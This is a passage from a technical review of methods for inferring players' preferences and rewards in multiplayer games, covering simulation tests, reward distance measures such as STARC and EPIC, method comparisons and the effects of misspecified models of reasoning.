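| Cilan and Özgövde | Training | Players with randomly drawn targets | Six measures of style |
| Manning and Horton | Prompts | One play of each game | Depth of reasoning |

Simulated players whose policies come from solving for an equilibrium do exactly what their rewards and $\beta$ imply, so any error in recovering their preferences comes from the inference method or from a lack of data. This works only in games small enough to solve. Training networks to play can handle larger games, but a trained network usually plays somewhat worse than the best policy. An observer may then mistake a failure to learn for a preference, as with the half-trained chefs.

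In a solved game, the experimenter can easily set the amount of noise by choosing $\beta$. If there is little noise, observers can tell which action the players prefer but hardly how strongly, and if there is a lot, they can learn little about either. A trained network's noise depends on the training method and need not follow a softmax. Language models may choose with too little noise for observers to infer how strong their preferences are. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports in its literature review that more capable language models are more deterministic.

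Simulated players can be given varied partners in two ways. Villin and Dimitrakakis compute a separate equilibrium for each group, so a player adopts a new policy when its partners change. McKee and colleagues train one policy per player for all groups. That policy can react to what the others do, but it is a compromise across many possible partners and need not be an equilibrium in any one group. Most of the inference methods assume equilibrium play, and recordings of players trained this way with different partners can violate that assumption.

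Each event-preference chef appears in recordings only with the partner trained to suit it, whereas the populations that share a single reward appear in every pairing. The recordings of chefs whose preferences differ are therefore less useful for identifying preferences.

None of the trained populations in the table includes players who want others to do badly. Villin and Dimitrakakis do include such players, and their kitchen experiment uses only mildly hostile chefs, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Success on any of these populations is evidence about the preferences in that population. A method that separates $\lambda = -5$ from $\lambda = 5$ may not distinguish a slightly spiteful chef from an indifferent one.

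## Simulation tests of recovery against known rewards

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the players' rewards and so can check how closely an inference method recovers them. The result depends heavily on how closeness is measured, because two reward functions with very different values can lead to exactly the same play.

### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is squared error, the average of the squared differences between the inferred and true numbers. Villin and Dimitrakakis rescale it so that 1 is the expected error of random guessing. For altruism levels, that baseline is easy to beat. If random guessing means drawing a level evenly between −5 and 5, its expected squared error is 16.7. A program that ignored the recordings and always answered 0 would have an expected squared error of 8.3, and so would score 0.5.

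Squared error can mislead when comparing reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can be far apart and still rank all policies in the same order, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. For example, a method that infers exactly twice the true reward has the same squared error as one that infers zero everywhere, even though play often cannot reveal the reward's scale, in which case no method could do better than the first.

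Pearson's correlation measures how close the true and inferred rewards come to lying on a straight line, from −1 to 1, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Neither changes when the rewards are multiplied by a positive constant, but both can change under potential shaping. Suppose a cook earns 1 for putting an onion in the pot and nothing for any other move, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The shaped reward below uses a potential of 1 while the cook holds an onion and 0 otherwise.

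| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Loss compared with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an onion | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait with empty hands | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Put the onion in the pot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep holding the onion | 0 | −0.1 | −0.53 |

Under both rewards, the cook's best strategy is to fetch onions and pot them without delay, but the correlation between the two rewards over the four moves is −0.28. The correlation also depends on how often each move occurs. If the cook spends 45% of the time picking up onions, 45% potting them and 5% on each of the other two moves, it falls to −0.80. Someone who looked only at this number would think the inferred reward was nearly the opposite of the true one.

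The last column is the same for both rewards, and it illustrates the idea behind STARC. Skalse and colleagues first convert each reward into a standard form that shaping cannot change. One such form is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy and $V^\pi$ is its value under $R$. The table uses the policy of fetching and potting without delay. The second step divides the result by its overall size, which removes the scale, and the third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss from optimising one reward in place of the other.

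STARC requires the game's transition probabilities. An earlier distance, called EPIC, does not. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping by averaging over states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$ that they draw independently:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

They then compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards and turn it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance limits how much a player can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a player can never lose more than 20 in total, yet even in the most favourable case, Gleave and colleagues' bound falls below 20 only when the correlation exceeds 0.97.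 Skalse and colleagues also argue that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case loss as they define it.

EPIC draws states independently, so it also evaluates rewards for impossible moves, such as putting an onion in the pot and still holding it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be badly wrong for such moves, since no recording contains them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines the further problems that arise when recordings cover few transitions.

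Both distances assume a single decision-maker. An experimenter could apply STARC to one player in a game by treating the partners' policies as part of the environment, but a distance of zero would then guarantee nothing about new partners. None of the multiplayer tests below reports either distance, so some of the errors they report may be harmless reward shaping.

### Random games with hidden altruism levels

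Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on their 512-state random games with three players at a time. The 200 recordings came either from a single group or evenly from all four. The table gives average errors over 10 runs.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group | Intrinsic reward error, four groups | Intrinsic reward error, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 0.024 | 0.352 | 0.065 | 0.474 |
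| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.120 |
| PORP with QIG | 0.392 | 1.431 | 0.338 | 1.003 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | – | 1.526 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 | – | 1.555 |

PORP starts from the observed policies and uses one of two gaps, PSG or QIG, to measure how far they are from equilibrium. DRP predicts play from each candidate reward. With four groups, PORP with PSG was the most accurate, with a score of 0.024. If random guessing again means a uniform draw, that score corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in the altruism level, which is too large to tell a slightly spiteful player from an indifferent one.

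For intrinsic rewards, only the ratios between the methods' errors are informative, because the original table labels the errors with a factor of 1,000 that does not fit the scale. If the true errors were 1,000 times smaller than the printed numbers, even MAMQL would be almost perfect, and if they were 1,000 times larger, PORP would be 65 times worse than guessing.

#### How fair the comparison is

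MAMQL and MA-AIRL were not designed to infer altruism, so Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted both to the altruism model and gave them the true $\beta$, which their own methods did not have. They did not extend either baseline to several groups, so the fair comparison is between one-group results. The altruism error of PORP with PSG is 2.4 times lower than MAMQL's when PORP sees one group and 36 times lower when it sees four. PORP and DRP also have the game's transition probabilities, which MAMQL and MA-AIRL do not use.

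A lack of information can't easily explain MA-AIRL's score of 3.313, since a program with no information could score 0.5. On the same reading of the scale, a program that always picked the extreme level with the wrong sign, −5 for every helpful player and 5 for every hostile one, would score 3.5. Something in the adapted method seems to have caused systematic errors, so the score is weak evidence about the original MA-AIRL.

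It is also unclear how noisy the players were. Villin and Dimitrakakis report $\beta = 0.1$. Under their softmax formula, if all actions had the same later consequences, a player with one rewarded action out of five would choose it about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for a player without preferences. An observer sees each player in each state about 290 times, so chance alone would move the observed frequency by more than two percentage points, and rewards would be very hard to recover. Villin and Dimitrakakis also describe a prior that favours small values of $\beta$ as an assumption that play has little noise. Both points suggest that the experiments used $\beta$ as a temperature, in which case the player would choose the rewarded action more than 99.9% of the time.

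#### Why one group was nearly enough for DRP

Their theorem requires observing each player in two groups, yet DRP's altruism error was only 0.059 (standard error 0.008) with one group per player. With four, it was 0.040 (standard error 0.007). Given these standard errors, even this small difference may be partly chance.

The simulation contains a clue that the theorem does not use. Every true intrinsic reward is 0 or 1, and DRP and PORP consider only rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every state $s$ a selfish player has an action $a$ with a reward of 0 and an action $b$ with a reward of 1. A shaped reward stays within the range only if it does not lower the first or raise the second, which requires

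$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s') \mid s,b] \;\le\; \phi(s) \;\le\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s') \mid s,a].$$

In the state where $\phi$ is highest, the right-hand inequality implies $\phi_{\max} \le \gamma\phi_{\max}$, so $\phi_{\max}$ cannot be positive. In the state where $\phi$ is lowest, the left-hand inequality implies $\phi_{\min} \ge \gamma\phi_{\min}$, so $\phi_{\min}$ cannot be negative. The potential must therefore be zero everywhere, and a second group isn't needed to remove the ambiguity. If half of all state-action pairs carry a reward, about 94% of states have both rewarded and unrewarded actions. Altruistic players have more unknowns, but the same limits apply to them.

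This makes DRP's result compatible with the theorem, but also means that the result may not carry over to people, whose rewards have no known floor and ceiling. With the same amount of play by the same single group, DRP had an error of 0.059 and PORP had an error of 0.352, so most of PORP's error must come from its method rather than from missing information. DRP has an advantage in this test because its central assumption, that players follow an exact quantal response equilibrium, is true. PORP assumes only that they are close to one.

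DRP's accuracy is expensive. It took about 6,200 seconds with four groups, compared with 384 for PORP with PSG.

#### Four players and different priors

DRP did less well in the 16-state games with four players at a time. There, Villin and Dimitrakakis found it extremely difficult to infer altruism or intrinsic rewards from one group. Five of the 15 possible groups were enough to reduce the ambiguity substantially. Using more groups did not always help, because the total number of recordings was fixed, so each group had fewer.

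DRP's errors in these games grew with the number of recordings. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that equilibria become harder to fit to larger datasets. An exact Bayesian calculation should become more accurate on average with more data when its assumptions hold, so the problem is probably in the approximate search for plausible rewards. The success with one group of three players is therefore not a reliable guide to results with larger groups.

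In further tests on games with 343 states and three players, Villin and Dimitrakakis varied the assumptions. PORP with PSG gave stable results for $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.5, but both DRP and PORP performed poorly when play was almost random or almost deterministic. The prior for intrinsic rewards mattered much more than the prior for $\beta$, which had little effect. Both methods did badly when the prior for intrinsic rewards was too narrow or too wide, and with a nearly uniform prior their estimates of those rewards were no better than guessing. (This prior is a bell curve centred on zero, over a parameter that the program converts to a reward. Zero becomes a reward of 0.5, so states without evidence receive a middling reward rather than none.) Researchers studying real players don't know the true rewards, so they can't check a prior against them as an experimenter can in a simulation.

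### Players who move around

Zhang and colleagues tested MA-UITD, their method for fixed recordings, on three games in which players move in two dimensions. In Simple Spread, two players cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, one player tries to reach a landmark while an adversary physically blocks it. In Gems, a red and a blue player can each collect a gem of their own colour for a reward of 1, or collect a purple gem together for 6 each.

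The first test compared MA-UITD with MAMQL and MA-AIRL. Players chose from a short list of possible actions, as MAMQL requires. The table shows the correlation between true and inferred rewards for individual moves in 500 unseen episodes, averaged over three training runs. Each cell gives Pearson's correlation, then Spearman's.

| Method | Simple Spread | Simple Push, adversary | Simple Push, other player | Gems |
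|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-UITD | 0.940, 0.942 | 0.564, 0.372 | 0.854, 0.554 | 0.711, 0.321 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.641, 0.745 | 0.178, 0.145 | 0.581, 0.375 | 0.230, 0.145 |
| MAMQL | −0.140, −0.154 | 0.081, 0.000 | −0.003, −0.074 | 0.142, 0.174 |

MA-UITD scored highest on every measure. Part of its advantage may come from its assumption that rewards depend only on the state in which the players arrive, which is true of the rewards in these games. Shaping also adds a term for the state the players leave, so the assumption excludes most shaped rewards. MAMQL allows rewards that depend on the state and all the players' actions, so it could infer a shaped reward that explains the play well but has a correlation near zero with the true one. A distance such as STARC would help to separate harmless shaping from real mistakes.

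The inputs also made the rewards easier to recover. In Simple Spread, all three methods received the distances between players and landmarks, which the reward depends on. A researcher studying people or animals would first have to guess which quantities matter to them.

For continuous movement, Zhang and colleagues report results only for MA-UITD. Its Pearson correlation was 0.828 in Simple Spread and about 0.65 for both players in Gems. In Simple Push, it was 0.717 for the player heading to the landmark and 0.339 for the adversary. The 0.717 result varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.219. Spearman's correlation was lower in every case, between 0.29 and 0.40.

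Zhang and colleagues attribute the low Spearman correlations to the many moves with similar rewards, where a small error can reverse the ranking. In Gems, the measure itself imposes a limit. Suppose a share $p$ of moves earns a reward and all the others earn exactly zero. Even if a method ranks every rewarded move above every unrewarded one, small differences among its estimates for the unrewarded moves prevent a perfect score. The highest possible Spearman correlation is then about

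$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

In the version with a short list of actions, the 500 test episodes contain 10,274 moves. The experts' average return of 3.58 is about what each player would earn by collecting one gem per episode if half the gems were purple. That makes $p$ about 0.05 and the highest possible correlation about 0.37, so MA-UITD's 0.321 is close to that maximum.

### Why the same method scores so differently

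MA-AIRL's results were much better when it was introduced in 2019. Yu and colleagues reported Pearson correlations of 0.882 for a cooperative navigation game and 0.848 for a communication game, with Spearman correlations of 0.934 and 0.936. In a competitive game where one player keeps another away from a target, the average Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.694 and 0.721. But in Zhang and colleagues' Simple Spread, which closely resembles the navigation game, MA-AIRL's Pearson correlation was 0.641.

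One reason is that Yu and colleagues compared totals for whole recordings, while Zhang and colleagues compared individual moves. Suppose the cook from the earlier example picks up and pots onions without carrying them around in between. Each onion adds 1 to the true total and 0.9 to the shaped total, because most of the shaping cancels when a whole recording is added up. Over many recordings with different numbers of onions, the two totals have a correlation of exactly 1, although the correlation between individual moves is strongly negative.

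Totals are a reasonable test of whether the inferred reward can tell good play from bad, but they are too weak a test of whether it identifies which events a player values. A cook who loves picking up onions and one who loves potting them would look the same.

Training budgets also matter. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) write that MA-AIRL needs a lot of data and that earlier researchers had tested it with only a few players. Haynam and colleagues, who developed MAMQL, list 100,000 training episodes for MA-AIRL in all three of their games, compared with 4,000 to 13,000 for MAMQL. The identical figures look like a cap, so MA-AIRL may not have finished learning. In their version of Gems, where players can collect several gems in one episode, MA-AIRL earned 2.04 per player while the experts earned 14.42.

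MAMQL's scores vary just as much. In that game it earned 13.05, and at a four-way road junction it earned 1.71 against the experts' 1.72. Haynam and colleagues plot the squared error between true and inferred rewards, which they describe as 3 to 300 times lower than that of other methods, but they do not report correlations. Squared error increases when an inferred reward has the wrong scale, so some of this gap may reflect scale rather than preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' games, MAMQL's rewards had almost no correlation with the true ones.

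In all four studies, the researchers compared their own new method with older ones, and theirs performed best. Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings of all three methods, and Haynam and colleagues also tuned the competing methods, so poor tuning may not explain their results. But each group also chose the games, the measure and the form of the reward, so a ranking from one study is weak evidence about how the methods would compare on another kind of game.

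### Earning as much as the experts

Many studies also train new players on the inferred rewards and measure what these players earn under the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues explain that a correct reward will look wrong in this test if training goes badly, and that a wrong reward can look right. Suppose a player prefers state A to B and B to C, but a method infers that it prefers A to C and C to B. A new player trained on the inferred reward still goes to A and earns the highest true reward. But if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

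In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Simple Push with a short list of actions, MAMQL came closer than MA-AIRL to expert performance but recovered the true reward less accurately. The player heading for the landmark earned −7.44 with MAMQL and −7.89 with MA-AIRL, while the expert earned −7.23. MAMQL's inferred reward had a correlation of about zero with the true one, compared with 0.581 for MA-AIRL.

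Yu and colleagues found a similar divergence in the imitation method that preceded MA-AIRL. In the communication game, the imitating players earned −12.81, close to the experts' −12.71, but the Pearson correlation between the discriminator's signal and the true reward was only 0.612. In the navigation game, the correlation started high and fell sharply during training, as the imitation improved and the discriminator's signal became less informative.

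Players trained by MA-UITD can earn more than the experts they learned from. In the continuous version of Gems, they earned 3.98 on average and the experts 3.34. Zhang and colleagues had built the recordings from equal parts of fully cooperative and fully competitive play, so the experts often settled for a gem worth 1 when they could have shared one worth 6. The trained players earned more because they cooperated more often. If every episode ends with one gem per player, these averages imply that they took the purple gem about 60% of the time, compared with about 47% for the experts. In Simple Spread, where the inferred reward was more accurate, the trained players earned less than the experts, −36.8 compared with −33.3.

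## Tests in which players reason differently from the model

Every inference method assumes a rule by which preferences lead to actions. If the players follow a different rule, the method attributes the difference to their rewards and may even infer the opposite of what they prefer.

This can happen to the two chefs in the narrow aisle, who pass safely when both keep left or both keep right. Suppose a chef with $\beta = 2$ gains 1 from passing safely and expects the partner to step left 80% of the time. Stepping left is worth 0.6 more than stepping right, so the chef steps left 77% of the time. But the partner actually steps left only 20% of the time. An observer who assumes that players know each other's habits, as equilibrium methods do, solves $2w(2 \times 0.2 - 1) = 1.2$ for the gain $w$, gets $-1$, and concludes that the chef is trying to collide.

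### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work out $R$ and $p$ from it. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits, because some planner turns it into $\pi$. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

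Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. For example, a chef who passes onions might want nothing and act purely out of habit. The chef might instead get a reward of 1 for doing whatever the chef in fact does, or lose 1 for each of those actions and always pick the worst one available. Each of these explanations takes little more than a description of the policy, which any explanation has to be able to generate.

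The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with qualitative evidence. Their result about opposites is firmer. If the pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. The two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a chef who wants to help and mostly succeeds from one who wants to do harm and mostly fails.

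A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This doesn't matter if the only goal is prediction, but anyone who wants to help the chef needs to know which theory is right.

### Ways to separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

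The softmax methods also make some of these assumptions. Replacing $R$ with $-R$ and $\beta$ with $-\beta$ leaves the softmax unchanged, so only the requirement that $\beta$ be positive rules out the chef who tries to do harm and fails. No record of play could justify that requirement, but few people would dispute it.

Data from several settings can rule out other explanations, such as a fixed reward for passing onions, if the reward stays the same across settings. Such data cannot rule out the opposite pair, however, because that pair makes the same predictions with every partner.

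An observer may also have evidence of how the player reasons internally. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a program, an observer could tell from her code whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the observer knew what the variables in the code stood for. This is much harder to establish for the contents of a human brain.

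Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but the observer would still have to assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

### Errors of scale and errors of direction

Most researchers are willing to assume that players are trying to get what they want. They still have to worry about getting the details wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for a single decision-maker and unlimited data. The person's true rule $g$ turns the true reward $R^*$ into behaviour, while the observer assumes a rule $f$ and finds a reward $\hat{R}$ that satisfies

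$$f(\hat{R}) = g(R^*).$$

One question is when the inferred reward $\hat{R}$ is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward $R^*$. A weaker question is when the two rewards are guaranteed to have the same best policies.

An observer who assumes softmax choice but uses the wrong $\beta$ gets only the scale of the reward wrong, and still ranks policies correctly. Any other error about how the person chooses can change the ranking. The observer can still identify the best policies under many of these errors, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose a chef takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random between washing up and dropping a plate. The observer correctly infers which action the chef likes most, but also infers that the chef likes washing up and dropping plates equally. If the observer instead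 assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any error can lead to the wrong best policies.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse an inferred preference. Suppose an impatient chef with $\gamma = 0.5$ chooses between a snack worth 1 now and a dish worth 4 in three steps. The delay reduces the dish's value to 0.5, so the snack is ahead by 0.5. An observer who can measure this lead and knows that the snack is worth 1, but assumes $\gamma = 0.9$, will infer that the dish is worth only 0.69, less than the snack. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

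Errors about the environment's dynamics can also change which policies look best. In a multiplayer game, those dynamics include the partner's behaviour, so a player who misjudges a partner acts on different dynamics from the ones the observer assumes. This is what went wrong in the aisle. The effect depends on the size of the misjudgement. If the partner had stepped left 95% of the time instead of 20%, the observer would have inferred a gain with the right sign but the wrong scale, 0.67 instead of 1. When a reward has several parts, such a mistake can also change their relative weights.

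These results concern exact agreement between the rankings, so they don't show whether a small error in the assumed rule causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the reward with a STARC distance and conclude that very mild errors in the rule can cause very large errors in the reward. For example, when players are very noisy, with $\beta = 0.1$, a chef who prefers left by 1 steps left 52.5% of the time, and one who prefers right by 1 steps left 47.5% of the time. A bias of five percentage points unrelated to preferences is enough to make one look like the other, even though the STARC distance between their rewards is the largest possible.

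More accurate psychological models of players can reduce these errors, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of behaviour will be free of them.

### Players who reason a few steps ahead

Many simulation tests, such as Villin and Dimitrakakis's test of DRP, use the same rule to generate the play and to interpret it ($f = g$ in Skalse and Abate's notation), so the players reason as the model assumes. Such a test can show whether a method works with limited data and computing power, but not how well it works when players reason differently from the model.

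In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) call their simulated comparison with other methods mainly a "sanity check". Their method doesn't assume equilibrium. It models each player as reasoning to a limited depth, so players can be wrong about each other. A level-0 player maximises its immediate reward and treats the others as stationary objects. A level-1 player assumes that the others are at level 0 and makes a softmax choice, a level-2 player assumes that they are at level 1, and so on.

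The observer knows neither the rewards nor the levels. For each candidate reward, the method starts by treating all levels as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every recorded move:

$$P(k \mid \text{moves up to } t) \;\propto\; \pi_i^{k}(a_{i,t} \mid s_t)\; P(k \mid \text{moves up to } t-1).$$

Here $\pi_i^k$ is the policy that player $i$ would follow at level $k$ under the candidate reward. The method then adjusts the reward to make the recorded moves more likely, averaging over the levels, and repeats the process.

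Tian and colleagues tested this on a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost tries to stop Pac-Man from collecting dots, and on a driving game in which one car has to merge in front of or behind another. They generated 30 interactions for each game, with random starting positions and levels. The inferred reward weights correlated strongly with the true weights and explained the play almost as well. The comparison methods assumed either that everyone reasons exactly one step ahead or that one player leads and the other follows.

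Each player had only three reward weights, so a method that ranked one player's weights at random would get the order right one time in six. None of the comparison methods assumed equilibrium play, so the test does not show how much worse an equilibrium method would have done. It also does not show what happens if real level-0 players behave differently from the assumed ones, although every higher level depends on level-0 behaviour. Tian and colleagues then used recordings of real drivers, for which they had no true rewards to compare with.

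### Shared signals and reactions to the last move

Players may also coordinate more closely than independent choices allow. At a traffic light, for example, each driver acts on a signal, and neither gains by ignoring it as long as the other obeys. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. If a bell signalled both chefs in the aisle to step left half the time and right the other half, they would never collide. But an observer who looked at each chef separately would see only random steps, split evenly between left and right, which fit any payoff.

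*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares ways of inferring rewards in games with two players who each have two actions. The first estimator assumes that the players are in a correlated equilibrium. For games in which the players want to match or avoid each other's actions, the correlated equilibria form a shape with five corners, whose positions depend on one ratio of payoff differences for each player. The estimator searches for the payoffs and the mixture of corners that make the recorded actions most likely.

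Their second estimator assumes that both players repeatedly make softmax responses to each other's last move, and it fits the long-run frequencies of their actions. In the aisle, chefs who react this way can end up dodging from side to side together, and over the long run they collide half the time, however large $\beta$ is. Because the long-run frequencies are the same for any payoff, they contain no information about the chefs' preferences, although the order of the moves does contain some.

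The first test used a game in which each player chooses to go or wait and has two reward weights. The players followed a correlated equilibrium, which suits the first estimator. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated weights and includes an older correlated-equilibrium method for comparison.

| Estimator | 500 observations | 1,000 observations | 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
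| Correlated equilibrium | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Reactions to the last move | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 |
| Older correlated-equilibrium method | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 |

The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.15. At 500 observations, none of the estimators did much better than that. One reason is that the frequencies of four joint actions contain only three independent numbers, while the correlated-equilibrium estimator fits two payoff ratios and four independent mixture weights. Many different payoffs can therefore fit the same frequencies.

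In a simulated road crossing where drivers obeyed a shared signal, the correlated-equilibrium estimator predicted 86.4% of actions correctly and the older method 41.8%. For drivers without a signal, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues report 72.6% accuracy for the reaction-based estimator. They give no figures for the other methods, on the grounds that those methods' assumptions no longer hold, so the claim that the reaction-based estimator is more robust lacks a direct comparison. When they fitted the correlated-equilibrium estimator to these drivers, it put all its weight on the one corner where the players choose independently, which correctly indicated that the signal was missing.

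### Firms close to equilibrium

Another approach keeps the idea of equilibrium but allows players to miss it slightly. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, measure how much the players could gain in total if each changed only its own action:

$$\ell_{\text{sub}} = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[\,U_i(x_i, \hat{x}_{-i}) - U_i(\hat{x})\,\big],$$

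where $\hat{x}$ is the observed play and $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff under the candidate parameters. The method averages this loss over the observations and looks for the parameters that minimise it. PORP can use a similar gap, but Feik and colleagues sum over the players and do not add a bonus for noisy play.

The standard alternative takes the slope of each player's payoff at the observed action and extends it in a straight line to the furthest action the player could take. This exaggerates small mistakes. Suppose a firm can produce up to 1 unit and earns $0.5x - x^2/2$ from producing $x$, which is highest at 0.5. If an observer records 0.55, the firm could gain only 0.00125 by correcting its output, but the slope-based loss is 0.0275, or 22 times as much. The method can reduce such losses with parameters that make payoffs almost flat, but these predict behaviour badly.

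Feik and colleagues tested the slope-based method and the new method on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms chose how much to sell in up to seven markets. When observations were almost exact, both methods predicted behaviour in new market conditions nearly perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the equilibrium quantities, the slope-based method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's errors grew slowly. With noisy data, more observations made the slope-based method less accurate but improved the new one.

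The noise in this test was random. A firm that always overproduces because it misjudges its rivals would still appear to have lower costs than it really has. Feik and colleagues also warn that a model can predict behaviour perfectly with the wrong parameters. The advantage disappears when a player's payoff is linear in its own action, because the two losses are then equal. This applies to a chef in a single-move game who chooses a probability of passing the onion, so the advantage may not carry over to such games.

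### Players who are still learning

Most methods assume that players have settled into an equilibrium, but their play before that point can reveal more. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses this earlier play to infer a game's payoff rule, such as a hidden system of tolls or bonuses. It does not try to infer players' private tastes, and if the players also cared about one another, the inferred payoff rule would wrongly include that concern.

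DIML assumes that each player keeps a score for every action and updates it after each round:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \alpha\, u_i(\cdot, a_{-i}(t)).$$

Here $u_i(\cdot, a_{-i}(t))$ gives the payoff each of the player's actions would have earned against the others' actual moves, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the player learns. The player then chooses an action by applying a softmax to the scores, with some random exploration. The method searches for a payoff rule that makes the whole sequence of moves likely.

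In the stag hunt, equilibrium play revealed only an average of the stag's advantage when the partner hunts the stag, $x = 3$, and when the partner hunts the hare, $y = -1$. The sequence of moves reveals both values if each hunter responds only to the partner's last move. With $\beta = 1$, a hunter will choose the stag 95% of the time after the partner has hunted the stag, which gives $x$, and 27% of the time after the partner has hunted the hare, which gives $y$. An and Du prove that this kind of recovery works for softmax responses in general, as long as the record covers enough of the others' possible moves.

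In simulations with four players and a randomly generated payoff rule, DIML recovered the payoff differences more accurately than a method that fitted a separate payoff for every combination of actions. Where the payoffs followed a simple economic formula, a method that knew the formula did better. An and Du also gave DIML wrong settings for how the players learn, such as a wrong $\beta$. In the games with four players or fewer, it then predicted poorly how the players would behave if their way of learning changed.

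Some of that failure may come from inferring payoffs at the wrong scale. An observer who assumes half the true $\beta$ infers payoff differences twice as large as the real ones. The observer would then predict that players with $\beta = 1$ choose an action worth 1 more than the alternative 88% of the time instead of 73%. Both of An and Du's measures penalise such errors, so their results do not show how often the wrong settings changed which actions looked better.

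### Several imperfect demonstrators

An observer can also assume only a limit on how much reward people lose through mistakes, without specifying how they make them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several people who act separately but share a reward function. For each demonstrator $k$, they keep every reward function under which that person's behaviour is within $\epsilon_k$ of optimal. The reward functions kept for every demonstrator form the feasible set. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

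One test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so none of them behaved optimally. The test measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the best possible behaviour under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a method that assumes noisy but otherwise optimal behaviour, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including the long routes they take because they don't know about the other portals.

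In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a small language model learned rewards from demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The noisy-behaviour method usually got the preference backwards, ranking the correct answer above a slightly faulty one only 32% of the time. The feasible-set method ranked the correct answer higher 70% of the time.

The feasible-set method requires the observer to know how large each player's mistakes are, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. If the assumed limits on these mistakes are too low, the method may rule out the true reward, and if they are too high, it rules out very little.

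## Tests of recovered rewards with new partners and new goals

A recovered reward should still be useful when the partners, the rules or the player's goal change. Researchers can test this in simulation by making such a change, giving the recovered reward to a new player and measuring what the players earn under the true rewards.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose an observer knows a chef's policy $\pi$ with one partner and proposes the reward

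$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

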